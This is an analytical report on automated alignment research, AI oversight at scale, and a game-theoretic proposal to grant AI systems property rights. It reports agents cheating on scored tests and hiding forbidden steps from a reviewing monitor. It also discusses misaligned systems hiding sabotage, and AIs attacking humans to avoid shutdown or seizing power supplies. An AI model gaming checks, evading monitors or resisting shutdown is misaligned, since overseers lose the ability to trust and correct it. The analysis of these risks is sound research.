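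The balance between attack and defence can differ between fields. Software companies can release a patch overnight, although hospitals may be slow to install it, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Governments could therefore allow the release of a model that is good at hacking once the main patches are installed, but withhold one that could help design a virus. They could measure the balance in each field by comparing the time defenders need with how far open models currently lag behind the most advanced ones.

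The quality of institutions matters most for *g*. A central project that courts, opposition parties and allied governments can inspect is much less dangerous than one that answers to a single office. But a country with such strong institutions could probably regulate several competing developers well too. Forethought notes that both arrangements need a competent government to work well. So the countries where a single project would be safest are also the ones that least need it, and a government too weak to regulate several companies is unlikely to control a project more powerful than all of them.

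## Delegating work to AI systems and granting them rights

Two proposals for preventing an abrupt loss of control would give AI systems a larger role. The first would have them do much of the safety research and monitor other AI systems, because people may be too slow to keep up. The second would let them sign contracts and own property, which would give a misaligned system a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. But both could make a gradual loss of control more likely, because people owe much of their influence to work and wealth, and the proposals would shift some of each to AI systems.

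### Safety research by AI systems

AI models already help develop their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they could speed up alignment research as much as they speed up that development. If they can't, each new model may be developed with less safety work than the last.

The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents tried to fix ten familiar faults in small language models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read about earlier methods, wrote a short paper describing a new one, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate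 program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The agent used the score to plan its next attempt, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, so raising a model from 40 to 70 percent on a test would close half the gap. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even one test. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

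For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working that long would cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20 percent, but the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The study is more convincing as evidence that agents can search cheaply through variations on known methods. On sycophancy, the tendency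 to give in to users, 98 percent of the agents' proposals used the same published technique.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If AI becomes too capable for people to align directly, developers may have to rely on a chain of models in which each aligns a stronger one, and mistakes could build up. If each step had a 95 percent chance of introducing no serious hidden flaw, the chance of ten steps introducing none would be about 60 percent.

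### Faults without a test

These agents need a test on which they can improve their scores, and there may be no such test for the most dangerous faults. After some of its models hacked real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not shown signs of misalignment this severe. An automated researcher would have had no score showing that anything was wrong. Chen and colleagues say some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes experiments slow. Feedback is easier to get in capability research, so automation could speed up that work more than safety research.

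When no test exists, somebody has to judge whether the research is sound. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems, because human judgement is flawed and can miss their errors. A misaligned automated researcher could also introduce errors on purpose.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some agents copied a test's format into their training data or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. However, the monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the model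 still tends to write down what it is doing, but warns that future models might not.

Automated research is therefore a good investment for faults that people can already measure. On harder problems, it could raise or lower the risk of an abrupt loss of control, depending on how well people can check the work.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The index runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 percent of cases, and none of the measured work reached level 5.

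Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so a model that misjudges its own contribution would distort the index. A Level 4 rating also doesn't show whether the supervisor could have spotted a mistake. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators. They could help with both problems by rating a sample of the work themselves.

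Anthropic has delegated much of the supervision too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. If each took an hour to read, reading them all would require 2,500 full-time staff. Checking agents one by one may not be enough, since research on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

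In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Within AI-driven research, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic cautions that some safety work needs time more than computing power. Still, if agents speed up each kind of research in proportion to the computing power it gets, most of the speed-up will go to capability research.

### How delegation wears down checking

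As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code used to take four-fifths of the time and review one-fifth, even instant writing would make the whole process only five times faster. To go faster still, the company has to spend less time on review or hand it to AI as well.

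A hypothetical safety team runs some experiments itself and checks 100 results a year from an AI system. Ten are wrong and the reviewers find nine, so the team records an error rate of 9 percent. The system is evidently useful, so the team hands over its remaining experiments.

Five years later the system produces 1,000 results a year, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers have a tenth of the time for each result. Many have never run an experiment, and the others are out of practice, as the Polish doctors seem to have been within months of getting AI. They find 15 of the errors, so the recorded error rate is 1.5 percent. The system looks six times as reliable as before but is only twice as reliable. Undetected errors have risen from 1 to 35 a year. A manager who sees only the recorded rate will conclude that the team has too many reviewers.

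People now treat the failure to find errors as evidence that there are few, and use that to justify delegating more work. This is one way control could be lost gradually. It also matters for an abrupt loss, because a misaligned system could hide sabotage among the 35.

### Governments in the same loop

A ministry that adopts AI for its own work faces the same loop but gets less feedback. Alignment researchers can often train a model and see whether their method worked. A ministry that wrongly refuses a disability claim may never find out, because the claimant may not know the decision was wrong or may lack the energy to appeal.

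Courts, auditors, journalists and opposition parties have a right to look at a government's work and can catch what a ministry misses. Few companies face similar scrutiny. These checks weaken if everyone uses the same AI. If one model drafts an official's refusal of a claim, advises the claimant and prepares the judge's summary, all three people may accept the same mistake.

Governments should use AI for some of their work. The public loses little influence when AI translates text or searches for documents, and officials could spend the time saved on harder cases. The public would lose more influence if governments handed over decisions about someone's liberty or income, or the regulation of AI itself. A regulator that relies on a company's model to judge that company's safety claims has lost most of its independence, even if its staff sign every report.

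Review stays meaningful only if someone regularly measures which errors it misses. The hypothetical safety team could pick 60 of its 1,000 results at random each year and have people repeat the work from scratch. If the full set contained 50 errors, they would find three on average, while the recorded error rate would predict one. The manager could tell from that gap that review was failing, and repeating the work would keep people in practice. Planting known errors, as suggested earlier for benefits offices, also measures what review misses, but it tests only for errors that somebody has thought of.

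Chen and colleagues made their agents write up each method before seeing its results, so that an agent could not invent a justification afterwards. Ministries could require the same of an AI system that recommends a policy. A monitor built by a different developer would be less likely to share the blind spots of the system it watches. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether oversight keeps pace as AI research speeds up. A government or developer could go further and forbid staff to delegate more work than they can check. That rule would directly stop the loop, but it would give up much of the speed that made delegation attractive, so a company is unlikely to adopt it unless its rivals have to as well.

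### Why AI systems might fight

The second proposal assumes that alignment has partly failed and that capable systems with unwanted goals already exist. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law would push people and such systems into conflict. An AI system is its owner's property. The owner will want to shut down or retrain a system that pursues unwanted goals, and the police and courts will back the owner. The system therefore has a reason to disable everyone who might help switch it off.

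They model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, in which each can attack the other or leave it alone. The AIs are roughly as capable as people, so neither side is sure to win. The post *From Conflict to Coexistence* says that the literature has almost no formal models of this kind, and that Salib and Goldstein's is a notable exception. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

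| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The amounts are illustrative, and only their order matters for this result.

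Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to be shut down. A treaty against fighting would be worthless, because a victorious side would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but they would have to leave the AIs more than the 1,000 the AIs could get by fighting, and keep more than the 3,000 humans would get by leaving the AIs alone. Both are possible if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if losses from exploiting or attacking the AIs reduce the total to 3,999. Such a right would also burden the humans who grant it without benefiting them, so the AIs would expect them to break their word.

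### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power and go to court if it didn't receive it. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. If each deal is worth 3 to each side and attacking would gain the attacker 5,000, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than it could have by attacking.

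| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Granting AI systems rights makes peace possible, but it doesn't remove the danger of war. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so mutual war remains a stable outcome alongside mutual trade. Larger gains from trade reduce how confident each side must be that the other will keep the peace. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI system should trade only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that humans will keep the peace. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough.

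Whether an AI system prefers making deals to attacking also depends on its patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if the tendency is weak. If each deal were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series would add up to only about 3,000, and attacking would be the better choice. At 0.01 percent, the total would be about 30,000. A system that makes thousands of deals a day could easily be patient enough, but one that expects its developer to replace it next month might not be.

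The model also assumes that the reward for attacking stays the same, but a system that earns money can spend it on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold some rights that people have, including the rights to improve themselves, reproduce and keep their affairs private. They are undecided about political rights.

Some evidence suggests that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries see less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea, but they involve only groups of people, who can't copy themselves or become many times more capable within a year, as AI systems might.

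### How long people would have something to sell

Peaceful trade requires that people still have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could, even if AI were better at everything. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. An AI system short of chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers so that it can use its computing power for work it values more.

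Salib and Goldstein's plan stops working if people use up the resource the AI system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. The plan's safety therefore depends partly on which resource runs short first, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

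### Losing wealth without a fight

Suppose the bargain works and nobody attacks. AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth at first. Their holdings grow by 20 percent a year, because they work without rest and reinvest nearly everything, while human holdings grow by 3 percent. Without any theft or forced sales, AI systems own half of all wealth after 30 years and about 95 percent after 50.

Human owners of AI companies could gather much of the same wealth even if AI systems had no rights, so a ban on AI property wouldn't prevent this concentration of wealth. But human owners can be taxed, outvoted or persuaded by other people, and they die, whereas an AI owner might keep its wealth and goals for centuries.

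The natural reply is that human and AI interests are not *zero-sum*, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In the example, people are more than four times richer after 50 years. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy from trade with AI, and might receive medical discoveries in return. People's share might also shrink less than in the example. As farming became more productive in the twentieth century, its products became cheap and its share of the economy fell. Similarly, AI could make most goods so cheap that a larger share of spending goes to work only people do.

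A small share of a vast economy can pay for a good life, as the reply argues, but its case that people could keep that share is less convincing. The owners of the other 95 percent could outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, and could also pay for most of the lobbying, research and media that shape the law.

Salib and Goldstein's own reasoning strengthens this worry. They distrust a right not to be deleted because it burdens the stronger party without benefiting it. Once people have nothing left to sell, their rights to property and pensions are of the same kind. Salib and Goldstein also explain that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. So they agree with Kulveit and colleagues that rights are safest when the people who hold them are useful to those with power.

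Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because most rich countries protect their income even though they do little paid work. But pensioners vote, and today's workers expect to become pensioners, while AI systems don't expect to become human. Aligned systems might protect people's income because they care about people, but the bargain is designed for systems that don't.

### Limits on what AI systems may own

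Supporters of the programme to keep people needed, described earlier, would ban AI systems from owning assets. A ban would also remove the incentive for peace that ownership creates. Narrower limits might keep that incentive while preventing AI systems from gaining so much influence.

| Limit | Reason for AI to keep the peace | Protection of people's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total earnings | Ends when the system reaches the cap | Strong |
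| Cap on holdings, with free spending | Mostly survives | Moderate, since AI could still spend on lobbying |
| Computing credits that nobody can resell | Survives if the system's goals need only computing | Strong |
| Ban on owning land, media or companies | Mostly survives | Covers only the assets on the list |

A cap on total earnings is the worst of these. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI system that could never earn more than 3,000 from trade would do better to attack for 5,000. A cap on holdings avoids this problem because the system can spend what it earns on its goals and then earn more. This would give it a continuing reason to trade while limiting how much wealth it holds.

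Non-transferable credits look like the best compromise for a system whose goals need only computing, such as Salib and Goldstein's imaginary AI that wants to find prime numbers. The system could use the credits to search for primes but not to buy a newspaper or a power station. The credits would be less useful to a system that wanted to change the outside world. Any system could evade the limit by doing favours for people who buy things on its behalf, so courts would have to treat such arrangements as fraud.

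An AI system could get around a cap on its holdings by copying itself. If each system may hold $1 million, 1,000 copies may hold $1 billion between them. The cap would have to cover all the copies together, or the law would have to stop systems from copying themselves, as Salib and Goldstein recommend for other reasons.

With invented payoffs, giving AI systems full property rights might be worth +3 if control is lost abruptly and −5 if it is lost gradually, so the policy breaks even when the probability of abrupt loss is about 63 percent. Giving them computing credits might be worth +2 and −1, which breaks even at about 33 percent. Under these payoffs, someone who thinks abrupt and gradual loss are equally likely should support the credits and oppose full rights.

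Beginning with the credits also makes sense because governments could add rights later but could not easily take them back. An AI system that expected to lose its property would have a reason to attack before the law changed, which is the situation that Salib and Goldstein's first table describes.
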